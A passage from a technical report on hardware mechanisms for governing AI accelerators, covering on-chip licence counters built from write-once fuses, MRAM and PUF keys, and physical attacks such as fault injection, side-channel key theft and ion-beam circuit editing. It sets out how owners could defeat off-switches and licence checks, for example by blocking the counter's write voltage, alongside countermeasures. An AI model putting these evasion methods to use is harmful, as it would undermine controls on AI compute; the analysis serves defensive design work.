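Foundries are developing two replacements that don't rely on trapped electrons. MRAM stores a bit as the direction of magnetisation in a stack of layers. RRAM stores it as the electrical resistance of a thin film, which voltage pulses can raise or lower. Both require materials that logic factories don't normally use. An engineer at the equipment maker Lam Research, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, warned that etching MRAM can scatter residue across the wafer and cause short circuits.

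| Memory | Qualified, in production or ready for it | In development |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC RRAM | 40, 28 and 22 nm; 12 nm for consumer products | 12 nm for cars; 6 nm |
| TSMC MRAM | 16 nm for cars | 12 nm for cars; 5 nm |
| Samsung MRAM | 28 nm since 2019; 8 nm, according to Samsung | 5 nm |

The TSMC entries come from TSMC's annual report for 2025. Mertens (2026), in *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*, reports Samsung's claim that its 8 nm yields are good enough for mass production. He dates 5 nm to the end of 2027 in the headline but the end of 2026 in the text. The later date is more likely because it matches the roadmap that Samsung (2023) published, and Borecraft's *Samsung secures a 5nm MRAM cell* (2026), a blog post from June, also gives 2027.

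Products lag behind these announcements. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) finds that most commercial chips with embedded MRAM or RRAM use 20 nm-class processes, though 16 nm car chips from TSMC and NXP are a recent exception. In May 2026 the design firms SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech announced a tape-out on Samsung's 8 nm MRAM process, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve 8nm eMRAM Edge AI SoC Tape-Out* (2026). Their chip, an AI processor for robots, cars and PCs, is a much smaller product than a data-centre accelerator.

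MRAM has still progressed faster than some experts expected. Geha predicted around 2018 that it would never work at high temperatures, but TSMC's 16 nm version passed automotive qualification in 2025, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million write cycles. TSMC also lists data centres among the intended uses of its 5 nm MRAM.

But TSMC began volume production of 2 nm logic in the same year that it qualified MRAM at 16 nm, so accelerator designers may have moved to newer nodes by the time 5 nm MRAM is ready. Using Samsung's version would mean changing foundry. Rewritable non-volatile memory on the die is not realistic for a chip being designed now on TSMC's 3 nm to 5 nm nodes.

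MRAM would also need testing against a hostile owner. Tiwari, who was selling flash, listed resistance to magnetic fields among its advantages. That resistance matters more when the owner might deliberately use a magnet to corrupt the counter.

### Fuses and antifuses

One-time-programmable (OTP) memory is available on leading-edge nodes. A chip can write each bit once and can't erase it. One of the two main kinds is the electrical fuse, a narrow strip of conductor. To write a bit, the chip drives a large current through the strip until the strip breaks or its resistance rises sharply. Each fuse needs a transistor big enough to carry that current, so the bits take up a lot of space.

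*Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs against copying, describes an antifuse as a standard transistor that has a high resistance until it is written to. Writing puts a high voltage across the gate oxide, the thin insulating layer beneath the transistor's gate, and permanently breaks it down so that it conducts. Antifuse cells are relatively small and can scale to 7 nm, but they need a higher voltage than ordinary logic and large supporting circuits, which add area and power consumption.

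A charge pump can produce that voltage on the chip. It charges a capacitor from the normal supply and then connects the capacitor in series with the supply, so the two voltages add. A chain of these stages can reach the level needed to break down the oxide. During manufacture, a tester can supply the voltage instead, which is enough for a key or a serial number, but a licence counter has to keep changing after the chip is sold, so it needs a voltage source at the owner's site.

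Suppliers sell OTP memory as hard macros. eMemory, a Taiwanese company that licenses memory designs, offers one called NeoFuse. eMemory (2025) reports stable production on TSMC's N7 and N6 processes. eMemory (2023) announced qualification on N5, and eMemory (2024) announced it on N4P, a later member of the 5 nm family. Its *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications* also lists N5A, the automotive version of N5. Electronics World reports that NeoFuse has also qualified on N3P, part of the 3 nm family. Synopsys is another supplier, and its *Future Microcontrollers Need Embedded MRAM (eMRAM)* advertises OTP memory that customers can write in the field, for advanced finFET nodes.

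The N4P version of NeoFuse needs no additional masks, so the foundry can make it with the same process steps as the rest of the chip. In this respect it is much closer to standard logic than MRAM is. But the supplier needs time to prepare a version for each node. TSMC began volume production on N4P in 2023, and eMemory announced NeoFuse's qualification on it in January 2024, so the first N4P customers might not have had it available.

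OTP memory also makes chips harder to audit. Inspectors can check mask ROM by taking apart a sample of chips, because its contents should be the same on every chip, but OTP contents can differ from chip to chip. This is one reason to keep the regulator's public key in mask ROM. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that if the key were stored in antifuses instead, someone could write the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

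### Building a counter from write-once bits

A monotonic counter can be a row of OTP bits, all unwritten at first. The chip writes the next bit for each event, and the count is the number of bits written. O'Gara and colleagues call this unary counting and consider it practical only for rare events, such as licence activations. Ordinary binary numbers wouldn't work, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, and write-once memory can't turn the last digit back to 0. Counting to 2,047 takes 2,047 bits in unary, compared with 11 in binary.

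*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses this method in the security blocks that replace the random nonce with a block number and a licence count. One licence a day for five years is 5 × 365 = 1,825 licences, so the proposal sets aside 2,000 bits.

The 175 spare bits cover 35 restarts a year. Each restart clears the block's allowance, which uses another licence and another bit. At two licences a day, the rate the proposal assumes elsewhere, the block would need 3,650 bits, not counting restarts.

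When the row is full, the block has to reject all further licences. Otherwise, the owner could keep reusing the last licence because the count would no longer change. The length of the row therefore limits the life of the chip, and an honest owner who restarts often will reach the limit sooner.

One central counter with a 2,000-bit row would use about 1.2% of the N3P macro, which holds up to 163,840 bits (4,096 × 40). But if each of ten thousand security blocks had its own row, the chip would need 20 million bits, or about 122 macros' worth. Petrie's area estimate for the off-switch doesn't include this storage. Designers could give counters to only a few of the blocks, or share one counter among many, but an attacker who defeated a shared counter would defeat every block that relied on it.

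Existing chips have much less room. If firmware could use 100 spare fuse bits, which is within the range Petrie guesses, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. With 20 bits, each would have to last three months. Long licences suit an authority that wants to track ownership, but they are a poor way to stop a chip quickly.

### When the write fails

An owner who can prevent the chip from writing a bit can use the same licence repeatedly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that antifuses depend on a high-voltage source outside the security block, which an attacker might disable. Suppose the block checks a valid licence, sends the command to write the next bit, and adds a day's allowance. If the voltage never arrives, the bit isn't written, so the count doesn't change. At the next check the block still requires the same licence, which the owner can supply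 again.

Under the proposal, several blocks are expected to share one charge pump. This makes the attack more serious, because disabling one pump could stop the counters in all of those blocks.

The remedy is for the block to read the bit back before it grants any use:

1. The block counts its written bits and requests a licence for that number.
2. It checks the signature on the licence that comes back.
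3. It writes the next bit in the row.
4. It reads that bit. If the bit is still unwritten, the block stops and grants nothing.
5. If the write succeeded, the block adds the allowance.

With this order, an attacker who disables the pump only stops the chip from accepting new licences. If the power fails between the third and fifth steps, an honest owner loses one licence and has to request another, which is a minor inconvenience. The firmware licence check follows the same order for the same reason.

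Reading the bit back works only if the result is reliable. An attacker who lowers the voltage instead of removing it might damage the oxide just enough for the bit to read as written now and unwritten later, perhaps at a different temperature. The designer can guard against this by requiring a strong reading before accepting the bit, or by writing several bits for each licence. An attacker could also try to disrupt the comparison with a sudden change in the supply voltage, which is a risk for any check on a chip.

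### Four alternatives and their costs

OTP counters are practical for a few thousand events. A scheme that must record more events, or that can't rely on a high-voltage source in the field, has four main alternatives.

| Approach | What the accelerator die still needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in a separate flash chip | A secret key shared with that chip | Another component to pair and protect |
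| Battery-backed memory | A protected connection to the memory | Power that must never fail |
| Key from a PUF | The PUF circuit and its correction data | No counter |
| No stored state | A random-number generator and a fixed public key | A new licence at every power-up |

An owner can restore old contents to ordinary flash, so the flash chip has to maintain the counter itself and prove that each reply is fresh. At the factory, the vendor gives the accelerator and the flash chip the same secret key. When the accelerator needs the count, it sends a nonce, a number used only once. The flash chip returns the count with a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can compute from the count and the nonce. A recorded reply is useless later because it was computed for an old nonce.

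Commands to raise the count need authentication too, and the flash chip must have no command that lowers it. An owner could still block a command by cutting the connection, so the accelerator has to read back the new count before it grants any use, just as it would with an antifuse.

Keeping the count on a separate flash chip that shares a key with the accelerator works on any node. The vendor writes the key into the accelerator at the factory, so the accelerator needs no high voltage after that. But an attacker can target whichever of the two chips is less secure. Anyone who extracts the key from the flash chip can build an imitation that always reports the count they want. If each pair has its own key, the attacker has to extract a new key for every accelerator. If the flash chip fails, an honest owner will need a trusted party to pair a new one with the accelerator.

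Separate memory chips also take up board space, use power and add delay, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Placing the flash die inside the accelerator's package would shorten the exposed connection, but the vendor would have to buy the die and arrange its assembly. The memory would also have to tolerate the heat in the package, which Geha estimated runs about 15°C hotter inside.

The H100 accelerator may already depend on a separate device for part of its security. According to the product brief that Petrie quotes, a "CEC device" handles firmware authentication and rollback protection. If that device stores the protected version number, it may be a more natural place for a licence counter than the GPU die.

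Rewritable memory can also preserve the unused part of an allowance, which OTP bits can't record in useful detail. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running total in SRAM and copying it to flash at regular intervals, because constant writing is slow and wears flash out. A capacitor could supply enough energy for one last copy when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could round its recorded use up at every start, so that an owner would gain nothing by cutting the power just before a save. Over five years, saving once an hour would take 43,800 writes, and saving every minute would take 2.6 million. TSMC has qualified its 22 nm RRAM for 100,000 cycles.

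Battery-powered SRAM avoids the wear problem because it can be rewritten without limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe a battery inside a protective enclosure that would keep the memory powered through restarts, shipping and months on a shelf. The chip has to treat a loss of battery power as tampering, because if the counter restarted from zero, an attacker could reset it by removing the battery. A flat battery would therefore disable an honest owner's accelerator until the vendor or authority restored it.

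O'Gara and colleagues suggest using capacitors to detect a battery that is running low, and placing large replaceable batteries outside the enclosure with smaller ones inside. Removing an outer battery would start a delay long enough for maintenance before the inner ones triggered a response. These additions take up space and can fail, and the supply has to last through storage and years of service. But the battery can also power tamper sensors and a clock while the accelerator is off.

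A PUF gives the chip a key without storing one while the power is off, but it can't count licence uses because the manufacturing variation behind the key doesn't change when the owner uses a licence. It could provide the key for an external flash counter, but designers would have to test its reliability on each node and store the data that corrects its errors. eMemory's N5 and N4P macros combine a PUF with OTP memory, so designers can use both.

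The remaining option is to store nothing. The main off-switch design does this by generating a new random nonce at each power-up. This avoids OTP memory and charge pumps, but the chip depends on a random-number generator whose quality is hard to verify, and on an authority that can respond whenever the power returns.

If a data centre with 100,000 accelerators and ten thousand blocks in each restarted, it would request a billion signatures from that authority at once. An authority built for the steady demand of a million such chips, about 230,000 signatures a second, would need 72 minutes to sign them all, even if it served nobody else. With one nonce per chip instead of one per block, as in Petrie's firmware version, it would need less than a second.

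A chip with no stored state has no identity of its own, because it has the same public key as every other chip in the batch and its nonce is only a random number. An approved owner could pass along nonces from smuggled chips, and the authority couldn't tell the difference. The authority could limit how many licences the owner receives, so each smuggled chip would use up a licence meant for a legitimate one, but it couldn't choose which chips run. Enforcing export rules that apply to particular chips therefore requires an identity key on each die, in OTP memory or from a PUF, even if the licences need no stored counter.

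## Physical attacks that defeat features made only of logic

An owner with a laboratory can attack a governance feature's circuits directly, even if the logic contains no mistakes. The owner may want to steal a secret key, so that another device can pass for the chip, or to force the chip to accept a licence it should reject, so that it keeps running.

Some features depend on secret keys. A chip signs its attestations with a private identity key, and anyone who copied that key could sign false reports about where the chip is or what it is running. A counter in a separate flash chip needs a shared key, and so does El-Hadedy's job gate. The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids this problem by storing only the authoriser's public key, which can't be used to sign anything. But each security block still has to check a signature against that key and act on the result, so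 an attacker who can disturb the check, or alter the circuit that acts on it, doesn't need to forge a signature.

### Access and equipment

The smartcard industry has rated the difficulty of such attacks for decades. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a standard from the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, sample chips and equipment it requires. It classes equipment with a purchase price of up to €10,000 as "standard", up to €200,000 as "specialised", and above that as "bespoke".

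Attacks also differ in how much they damage the chip. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of a security-focused processor design, sorts techniques into non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive. Broadly, a non-invasive attack leaves the chip intact, so an inspector may find no trace of it. A semi-invasive attack exposes the die, and an invasive one cuts into the circuits.

The table uses ENISA's price bands. They describe work on smartcards, so an attack on a large accelerator could cost more.

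| Attack | Access needed | Price of main equipment | Repeated on every chip? | Features most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Power, clock or close contact; an exposed die for lasers | Under €10,000 for electrical faults; up to €200,000 for electromagnetic or laser faults | Yes, and often for every check | Licence checks, counter updates |
| Side-channel measurement | A running chip | Up to €200,000 | Yes, if each chip has its own key | Attestation, licence checks that use a secret key |
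| Optical or electron-beam reading | An exposed die | From €10,000 to over €200,000 | Yes, if each chip has its own key | Keys in fuses or active circuits |
| Circuit editing | An exposed die that the attacker can cut into | From €10,000 to over €200,000 | Yes | Any feature with a single check or meter |
| Link tapping | The circuit board, or an opened package | Up to €200,000 for probes and protocol analysers | Yes, unless it reveals a shared key | External counters, limits on cluster size |

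### Stealing a key

A chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures those variations and uses statistics to infer a key, usually without damaging the chip. According to ENISA, a chip protected against power measurements may still leak through its emissions, and machine learning can defeat some protected designs. For many of these methods, the attacker must first learn what the leakage looks like on a similar chip with a known key.

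Researchers developed much of this work on smartcards and small controllers. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts and runs at gigahertz speeds, and O'Gara and colleagues say existing protections still need testing under those conditions. The noise from a busy accelerator might hide the signal from a small circuit that handles a cryptographic key, but an owner can run that circuit while the rest of the chip is mostly idle, so noise isn't a reliable defense.

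Ansari thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per security block is too tight once designers add side-channel protection and glitch detectors, which sense sudden electrical disturbances. The main design has little need for side-channel protection because it has no secret key for side-channel measurements to reveal. The variant with a secret key does need it, and every variant may need glitch detectors. Blocks twice the size would still take up very little of an H100.

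Attackers can also read a chip with light or an electron beam. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that the equipment chipmakers use to find manufacturing faults can also read out logic and memory. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, warns that attackers can image fuses. An identity key stored in one-time-programmable memory is therefore at risk even when the power is off.

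Reading a chip helps an attacker even if the chip holds no secrets. Electron microscope images can reveal how the circuits work and where they are weak, which helps the attacker plan how to force the result of a check. The attacker needs to do this analysis only once for each chip design.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many chips share it. If every accelerator has its own key, a thief who wants to hide 10,000 chips behind false reports may need 10,000 keys, and the authority can cancel any key it knows to be stolen. If all the chips share one key, the thief has to extract it only once. Under ENISA's scoring, once an attacker has extracted a master key common to all devices, the attack earns no further points for difficulty on the next device.

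### Forcing a check to pass

Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip so that it makes a mistake. It can be done through the power supply, the clock, heat, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. ENISA lists possible results including a skipped instruction, a reversed test, a corrupted counter and random numbers that are no longer random. Each of these could defeat a licence check. The loss of randomness would matter even for the off-switch, which relies on random nonces to reject old licences.

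Petrie observes that such attacks are usually unreliable against any one mechanism. This unreliability gives little protection when the owner can keep trying, and ENISA warns that a fault that works once in 100 attempts may be enough. A chip can penalise failed attempts only if it detects them.

The effect of a successful fault may be temporary. In Petrie's firmware scheme, one licence on an A100 runs for about eight days. An attacker who forced the licence check at every expiry would need about 445,000 successful faults a year to keep 10,000 chips running. This would be manageable with a cheap device that repeated the attack automatically, but not with an attack that needed a technician and a laser bench. The attacker would do better to force the firmware check at start-up, because a chip running altered firmware might stay unlocked until its next restart.

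Circuit editing permanently changes a finished die by using a focused ion beam to remove or deposit material, so an operator can cut connections and add new ones. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) describes the technique as well-established but highly specialised laboratory work. When wiring mistakes or logic errors reach finished silicon, chip companies use it to test a repair before paying for new masks.

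A single edit to a chip's circuit might disable a central licence check or permanently stop a meter. But an attacker would have to repeat the edit on each additional chip, and each attempt risks destroying an expensive accelerator. Neither a stored public key nor stronger cryptography protects against this attack, because it changes the circuit that uses the cryptography.

### Tapping the links

Some governance features depend on messages between chips. An attacker may listen to a link to learn a secret, or change or block messages to force a result. Links on the circuit board are the easiest to reach. Links between an accelerator and its high-bandwidth memory run inside the package, so an attacker must open the package without ruining the chip.

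*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* examines packages that combine dies from different companies. In most proposals, one die checks the others. The paper argues that this die can't observe everything that happens elsewhere in the package, and that the network connecting the dies may be compromised. It recommends monitors that are physically separate from that network. A governance circuit on one die would similarly have trouble verifying data from another supplier's die.

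Encryption helps protect signals from being read or altered. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted links between accelerators as a way to verify which chips are working together, and to limit the size of a cluster if the rules require it. Each end of a link needs a key, so the problem of protecting secrets returns. Tapping is less of a threat to the off-switch, because an intercepted licence works only for one nonce.

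Commercial confidential-computing hardware is meant to keep a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine. According to Bellemare, vendors generally don't promise that it will withstand physical attacks, and researchers have published attacks even on phone versions designed to resist them. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the security features of the H100, an accelerator already in use, don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

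### The cost across thousands of chips

An attack has a fixed cost, *F*, for research, equipment and the chips destroyed while developing it, plus a cost, *c*, for each chip the attacker then unlocks. Unlocking *n* chips therefore costs *F*/*n* + *c* per chip. If *F* is $100 million, it adds $10 million per chip when the attacker unlocks ten chips, but only $1,000 per chip when the attacker unlocks 100,000. So for an owner of many chips, *c* matters most.

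A treaty mainly needs to prevent chips from being unlocked in large numbers, because a single unlocked accelerator adds almost nothing to a state's ability to train advanced AI. O'Gara and colleagues put typical frontier training clusters at more than 100,000 H100s. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. For 10,000 chips, that budget allows $100,000 per chip, which is more than such a chip normally costs. The design therefore has to make unlocking each chip slow or unreliable, as well as expensive.

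ENISA scores the work of developing and demonstrating an attack ("identification") separately from the work of repeating it on another device using instructions from the first attack ("exploitation"). The standard then adds the two scores, so two attacks can get the same rating even if one is much easier to repeat on many devices.

Suppose one attack takes months to develop with custom-built equipment, but a competent technician can then carry it out in less than a day per device. Under ENISA's tables, it could score 21 points for identification and 9 for exploitation. A second attack might be easier to develop, scoring 14 for identification, but need over a month of expert work on each device, scoring 16 for exploitation. Both total 30, and in either case a chip that withstood all easier attacks would be rated resistant to a "moderate" attacker. On 10,000 accelerators, the first attack would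 take at most 27 years of bench time, or one year on 27 benches. The second would take more than 800 years. Treaty negotiators could learn little about which kind of attack they faced from a certificate based only on the total.

The standard also treats the need for many sample chips as an obstacle to an attacker. In its example, a manufacturer makes 20,000 devices, and an attack that takes more than 1,025 of them to develop counts as impractical. A state that already owns 100,000 accelerators could sacrifice 1,025 of them and lose about 1% of its stock.

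Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state. That depends on how many edits each chip needs. If a feature has one central check and each edit takes a day, 10,000 chips need 27 years of machine time, the same as the first attack above. At an assumed €5 million per machine, 27 machines could finish in about a year and would cost €135 million, well within Petrie's billion-dollar budget. If each chip needed 1,000 edits at an hour each, the work would take 10 million machine hours, or over 1,100 years. Ansari's argument is therefore much stronger for a distributed off-switch than for a single licence check.

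### Whether thousands of blocks favour the defender

Petrie claims that the embedded off-switch reverses the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one success, because the attacker has to get past every security block without damaging the chip. If the attacker gets past each of *m* blocks independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting past them all is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. With *p* = 0.99 and *m* = 1,000, that chance is about 0.00004.

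This result is very sensitive to *p*, as the table shows.

| Chance of getting past one block | All of 1,000 blocks | All of 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.00004 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 99.99% | 0.90 | 0.37 |

An attacker who fails on one block in 10,000 would unlock most chips that had 1,000 blocks. Industrial processes can become that reliable with enough practice, but nobody has shown this for attacks on circuits of this kind. Nobody has built the blocks either, so any value of *p* is a guess.

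The formula also assumes that the attacker has one chance at each block. An attacker injecting faults can retry, so *p* should be the chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose that a fault works once in 100 attempts and a block stays open until its allowance runs out. Opening 1,000 blocks one after another would then take about 100,000 attempts. At one attempt per second that is 28 hours, longer than the half-day allowance that Petrie assumes, so the first blocks would close before the last ones opened. At ten attempts per second it would take under three hours. The defence then depends more on limiting how fast an attacker can try, and how many blocks they can try at once, than on the number of blocks. Petrie proposes that blocks make their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't affect them all.

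Another assumption is that one working block is enough to stop the chip. Petrie's paper says in one place that an attacker must defeat every block, but elsewhere that the attacker must disable "the majority". The difference matters because software may avoid the parts of a chip that remain locked. Vendors already sell GPUs with some faulty cores switched off.

Suppose a chip has 100 cores with ten blocks each, and each block controls only its own core. If an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each block, the chance of freeing any one core is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90%. The attacker would end up with about 90 working cores, even though the chance of defeating all 1,000 blocks is 0.004%. To get the full benefit of redundancy, designers would have to put many of the blocks on functions that the whole chip needs, such as its internal network.

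#### Weaknesses that the blocks share

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because a designer normally copies one circuit thousands of times. If a shared weakness opens every block with probability *q*, the attacker's overall chance of success is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*m*</sup>. With *q* at 5% and the figures above, that chance is 5.004%. Increasing the number of blocks from 1,000 to 10,000 would still leave it at about 5%.

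The blocks could share a weakness in several ways. They might all have the same logic error or tend to produce predictable random numbers. They draw on a common power supply and may share a clock. A factory test mode might switch them off together, and a stolen signing key could unlock them all. These weaknesses also tend to cost little per chip to exploit. If software alone can exploit one, the owner can copy the program to the whole cluster for almost nothing.

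Petrie's mix of block types is meant to limit this risk, and he also suggests varying the physical layout of the main type. Suppose a chip has three kinds of block, with enough of each to stop the chip alone, and each kind has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that all three are flawed is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But a 1% chance of a weakness common to all three would raise the total to about 1%. Mixed designs help against mistakes in a particular circuit, but much less against a compromised foundry or a path through the chip that no block controls. Auditors would also have to check three designs instead of one.

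An attacker usually needs only one success, but redundancy requires the attacker to defeat every block when each must be attacked separately. Circuit editing is the clearest example, because every extra edit takes time and may ruin the chip. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, only about 37% of chips would survive 1,000 edits. If the blocks share a flaw, however, the attacker again needs only one success.

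### Small features and editing tools

Petrie also argues that advanced manufacturing protects the blocks, because features on nodes below 7 nm are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. This is a real obstacle, but it stops an edit only if the attacker has to work at that scale. Node names don't give the width of the wires, and wires in the upper layers of a chip are much wider than those next to the transistors. Petrie's proposal to place the security circuits right beside the logic they control would make it more likely that an attacker has to edit the small features.

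Chip designers still edit the circuits of advanced chips. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* describes work at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company, on editing advanced nodes through the back of the die with a low-energy ion beam. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes such equipment and hosted his talk, markets an editing system for chips with buried power rails and gate-all-around transistors, the successor to finFETs. A supplier's marketing is weak evidence of how well a tool works, but a customer's engineer is using ion-beam editing on advanced nodes. The limits of the most common tools therefore don't protect a chip from a state that can obtain better ones.

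Backside power delivery, a newer change in chip design, may be a stronger obstacle. Engineers usually examine a chip from the back, through silicon thin enough for infrared light to pass. Backside power delivery blocks this access by covering the back with metal, according to Electronics360. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) reports that the main optical techniques will no longer work on such chips. Electron beams can replace them but need a direct line of sight, so an ion beam must first open a hole from the front. Most high-performance chips have more than ten metal layers on that side, which leaves few clear routes to the circuits underneath.

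Chipmakers need to find faults in their own products, so they are already working around this obstacle. Senger, Posada and colleagues (2025) describe a new process at Intel for locating faults in these chips, in *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*. In *Die Level Fault Isolation*, from TSMC and Thermo Fisher, Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025) present electron-beam probing of a device on TSMC's A16 node, which has backside power. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) reports locating faults on a 2 nm process from the heat that transistors give off, and describes a way to strip back the metal.

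These papers concern reading and fault-finding, and don't show that anyone can edit a security block on such a chip and leave it working. Their engineers also had the manufacturer's help. For example, the method for choosing access holes uses the chip's own test data, which an outsider would have to steal or reconstruct. That adds to the attacker's fixed cost, but may not hinder a state that can order its own chip company to hand over the data.

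Backside power does not protect the accelerators now in use, because TSMC makes them on 3 nm to 5 nm nodes without it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel has its version in production on the 18A node, while TSMC plans to introduce its own with A16. For current chips, the package may be the greater obstacle to an attacker. In *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary*, Nvidia engineer Zhang writes that complex packages make it hard to prepare one die for analysis without damaging the other parts. An attacker who wants a working accelerator afterwards must also keep its memory stacks and connections intact.

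O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and ion-beam tools are becoming cheaper, while smaller features and extra metal layers make particular circuits harder to find. The same complexity makes hidden changes harder for inspectors to find, which matters because a compromised supply chain is, in Ansari's view, the more serious threat from states. Someone who alters the design or the masks pays a fixed cost once, and the foundry then copies the alteration into every chip. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips, but auditors would then have to see the same small features that he relies on to hinder attackers.

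## Physical unclonable functions on accelerator dies

A key stored in one-time-programmable (OTP) memory stays there when the power is off, so an attacker can try to read it. A chip with a physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by deriving its key from manufacturing variation each time it starts. Bellemare sees another advantage for people who don't trust the chip's maker. The factory can't choose or predict that variation, so the chip can create a key that nobody knows.

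### From manufacturing variation to a key

An SRAM PUF identifies a chip by the values its memory cells take at power-on. Each SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, with each feeding the other. When the power comes on, both inverters begin to switch, and a slight mismatch between their transistors decides whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. The mismatch varies randomly from cell to cell but is lasting, so a few thousand cells produce a pattern that mostly repeats each time the chip powers on and differs from chip to chip.

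Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, found that about 86% of the cells on 16 small microcontroller boards gave the same value at 1,000 start-ups in a row. The other cells sometimes flip, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. Chips therefore use a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that turns a noisy pattern into an exact key with the help of some stored data:

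1. At enrolment, normally in the factory, the chip reads its cells to get a pattern *R*. It also generates random secret bits and encodes them with an error-correcting code, which produces a longer string *C*.
2. It compares *R* and *C* position by position, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is the helper data, *W*. The chip stores *W* and erases *R* and *C*.
3. At a later start, the chip reads the cells again and gets *R*′, which differs from *R* in a few places. Comparing *R*′ with *W* in the same way gives *C* with errors in those same places.
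4. A decoder corrects the errors and recovers the secret bits.
5. The chip passes these bits through a hash function to derive the key that it will use.

Suppose the secret bit is 1 and the code repeats it five times, so *C* is 11111. If the cells read 01101 at enrolment, the helper data is the XOR of the two, 10010. At the next start, one cell flips and the reading is 01001. XORing that with the helper data gives 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

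Someone who sees only the helper data 10010 knows that the cells read either 01101 or 10010, but not which. The chip can therefore keep its helper data in ordinary memory. According to Synopsys' *SRAM PUF*, a supplier's description, this data can be stored outside the chip, works only on the chip that created it, and fails to produce a key if altered. An owner could disable the chip by deleting the data but would gain nothing by copying it to another accelerator.

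### Measuring reliability and uniqueness

Engineers judge a PUF by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ, usually given as a percentage of their length. The distance between two readings of one chip measures reliability and should be close to zero. The distance between readings of different chips measures uniqueness and should be close to 50%. A between-chip distance of 100% would be no better than zero, because flipping every bit of one chip's pattern would give the other's.

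Wang and colleagues switched their boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. The average within-chip distance rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, with the worst board reaching 3.25%. The between-chip distance stayed at 46.8%. These are good results, but the authors worked for Intrinsic-ID, a PUF supplier, and tested cheap 5-volt microcontrollers at room temperature.

*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) collects results from 37 PUFs that software can read from existing hardware. The table lists some of these results alongside those from the two-year test. Test conditions differed, so the table shows a rough range rather than a ranking.

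| Source of the pattern | Within-chip distance | Between-chip distance |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM start-up values, new boards | 2.5% | 46.8% |
| SRAM start-up values, after two years | 3.0% | 46.8% |
| Cache errors at reduced voltage | Up to 6% | 49% |
| DRAM errors when read too quickly | 6.4% | 48% |
| Arithmetic errors on an overclocked GPU | 9.9% | 55.6% |

Hamming distance can mislead when nearly every bit is 0 on every chip. Some DRAM PUFs, for example, record which cells lose their contents when the chip delays refreshing them. Few cells fail this way, so even two different chips agree on almost every bit. For these PUFs, Li and Merchant prefer to measure how much the two sets of failing cells overlap.

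Evidence from advanced nodes is encouraging but thinner. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs* compares simulations with real chips at 16, 14 and 7 nm, and reports low noise and only a marginal effect from temperature. *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm* (Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to screen out unreliable cells by applying a small electrical bias to one stage of each cell and excluding any cell whose output changes. This cut the bit error rate by a factor of 23 in one design and 39 in another. Those ratios show that the screening works, but a designer needs the absolute error rate to decide how much error correction a key requires. Kudva, Sinangil and Tell work at Nvidia, so the leading accelerator company has at least studied PUFs on the class of node it uses.

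### How much correction a key needs

A designer has to plan for the worst conditions in a chip's life. Design & Reuse's *SRAM PUF*, an article that promotes the technology, puts the noise in the field at typically below 10%. Taking 10% as the error rate and assuming that cells fail independently, a five-fold repetition code gets a bit wrong when three or more of its five cells flip:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

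All 128 bits of a key have to be right, so with an error rate of 0.86% per bit, the chance of a correct key is 0.9914¹²⁸, or about one in three. With fifteen cells per bit, the error rate falls to about 0.0034% per bit, and the key is wrong about 0.4% of the time. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, some 430 would still produce the wrong key after a restart. A second reading would correct some of these, but not those whose cells had drifted permanently.

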